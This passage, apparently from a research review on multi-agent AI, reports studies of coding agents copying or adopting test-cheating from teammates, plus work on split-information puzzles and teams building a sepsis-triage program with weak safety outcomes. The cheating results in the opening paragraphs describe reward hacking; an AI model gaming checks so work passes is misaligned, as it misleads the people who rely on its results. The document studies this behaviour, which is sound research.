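Cheating could spread without discussion, and a message recommending the cheat made almost no difference. With such a message in the team chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without it. A warning from an honest agent cut the number to 18. The recommendation and the warning were each a single chat message, so counting messages would not distinguish between them. The warning worked much less well once the check had accepted the cheat, and 82 per cent of agents then cheated despite it.

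Matching text could easily miss this kind of influence, because every agent that cheated in the first experiment wrote original code. Agents could also be influenced by teammates who didn't cheat. When GPT-5.6 Luna agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14 per cent cheated, compared with none of those shown an empty file. Tracing a cheating technique from one agent to the next would not detect this influence, because the teammates hadn't used one.

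Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission to cheat, and that the file also shows them a method that works. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96 to 68 per cent, which is evidence for the first explanation. The evidence for the second is that 68 per cent is still high, and that about a third of the agents that saw a cheat still cheated when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every one.

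In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. But none of the 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem cheated on it. In a separate experiment, agents given a new problem in the same conversation cheated in 70 per cent of cases if they had seen an accepted cheat, and in 32 per cent if they hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. The influence lasted mainly while the original conversation remained in the model's context.

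Researchers can measure more lasting influence by examining what agents choose to keep. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied how ideas, such as a devotion to whales, spread through teams of coding agents. They counted an agent as having adopted an idea only if its own memory file clearly advocated it. They also tried judging the agents' conversations and questioning the agents afterwards, but found the results noisy.

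### Puzzles with split information

When partners hold different information, researchers can test whether they shared it by checking their answer. *PARLEY* (Hernandez and Wilson, 2026) gave pairs of GPT-4o agents four kinds of puzzle, with up to 30 turns per puzzle. GPT-4o is an old model, so the failure patterns are more useful than the success rates. The last column shows results after the researchers added instructions for avoiding and repairing common failures.

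| Puzzle | What is split | Success | With repair instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | One agent sees the target sequence, the other places the symbols | 34% | 46% |
| Map | One sees the map, the other moves | 55% | 68% |
| Grid | One can place only X, the other only O | 73% | 80% |
| Scenes | Each sees a version with different objects missing | 80% | 88% |

The pairs solved 60.5 per cent of the puzzles without the added instructions and 70.5 per cent with them. This overall gain is statistically significant, although none of the four individual gains is. It doesn't show that repair in the conversation analyst's sense was responsible, because the instructions told agents not only to ask follow-up questions and confirm shared understanding but also to eliminate possibilities systematically and make one change at a time, habits that would help even an agent working alone.

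Hernandez and Wilson had GPT-4o list the errors in each conversation and sorted them into six patterns. Not using feedback, as when an agent resubmitted a rejected sequence, was the clearest sign of failure. It occurred in 78.5 per cent of failed conversations and 21.5 per cent of successful ones. Some of the difference must come from length, since failed conversations always ran for 30 turns and successful ones averaged about 11. Failure to check progress was more common in successful conversations.

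On a forum, the failed conversations would have formed the deepest threads, like the exchange between the Fibonacci pair, which repeated itself for thousands of rounds. Pairs still working at turn 12 had a 37 per cent chance of solving the puzzle, and those still working at turn 20 had a 19 per cent chance.

Sikarwar, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating about Space*, showed two agents the same room from different positions. One received a question, such as how many shelves the room contained, and could exchange messages with the other for up to ten rounds. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro with reasoning turned on, answered 72 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 95 per cent for pairs of people and about 30 per cent for guessing. It scored 92 per cent at identifying objects that both agents could see, but was close to chance at judging whether a map of the room was right.

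The models wrote an average of 438 words per conversation, compared with 200 for people. Models that wrote more were not reliably more accurate. Among conversations that went wrong at some point, people recovered in 79 per cent and the best model in 28 per cent. Sikarwar and colleagues call this the repair rate, but it counts only successful recoveries, and the model that judged them had the right answer. The rate therefore overlaps with accuracy and isn't an independent measure of how the partners dealt with trouble.

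A wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean communication failed. When one copy of Gemini 3 Flash saw both views, it answered 78 per cent correctly. Two copies that had to talk answered 68 per cent correctly. The single copy's error rate was therefore about two-thirds of the pair's (22 per cent compared with 32 per cent), even though it didn't need to communicate. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the other model tested this way, the fraction was about three-quarters.

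### Teams with a group chat

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied teams whose members could influence each other through shared files, with or without a chat. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The agents' instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and to keep costs below a limit that made this impossible. A manager divided the work among eight programmers, who shared a workspace but couldn't message one another.

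The teams' programs caught fewer cases than those built by a single agent. For Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share caught was about 59 percentage points lower. A group chat helped somewhat for two of the five models on this task, but it didn't reliably bring teams up to a single agent's level on either of the two programming tasks. The most reliable remedy was to name one programmer as safety lead and have the manager write a safety document before work began.

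Averaged across models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent keeps to its own part and assumes that another is responsible for the whole. The gap fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed missed cases and tried to fix them. This supports their explanation, but the model that labelled these behaviours had access to each program's final score, which may have influenced its labels.

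The safety document influenced the programmers without dialogue. On its own, it raised the share of cases caught by about 15 percentage points, with no increase in testing. The researchers infer that it made the programmers more cautious. The estimated gain from the group chat was 12.5 points and wasn't statistically significant.

Low safety scores don't show that the programmers lacked information, either. They knew about both goals, and a team could share every relevant fact and still decide to save money.

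### Why neither measure replaces the other

A correct answer is good evidence that information got through only if the agents had no other way to find it. Abrahamsson and colleagues ruled out other ways by using the private store. Sikarwar and colleagues removed questions that a strong model could consistently answer from one view. Some of the PARLEY puzzles provide weaker evidence. In the grid puzzle, both agents could see the grid, so each could have filled in its own symbols without reading the other's messages. In the symbol puzzle, the agent placing the symbols learned how many were wrong after each attempt, and could in principle have worked out the sequence alone. Running the same pairs with messages turned off would show how many puzzles they solved by talking.

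Even with such a control, success is weak evidence of how the partners treated each other. One agent may ignore an objection, repeat its instruction and turn out to be right, but a follow-up rate would still count the objection as unanswered. Researchers need that count to judge whether agents can hold each other to account, because an agent that ignored a mistaken objection might also ignore a sound one. To find out whether a security fix reached other agents, they need to check those agents' software instead.

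On an open forum, researchers rarely know the right answer, so they may score success by the form of the discussion. Yee and Koh identified 164 collaborative technical threads on Moltbook and judged 6.7 per cent of them successful. To succeed, a thread needed at least 0.5 points out of 1, with up to 0.7 for code, tests and valid syntax, and up to 0.3 for the length and sentiment of its comments. A thread in which one agent told another to change a permission setting, and the second reported that its backups worked again, would fail if neither posted code, because it could score at most 0.3.
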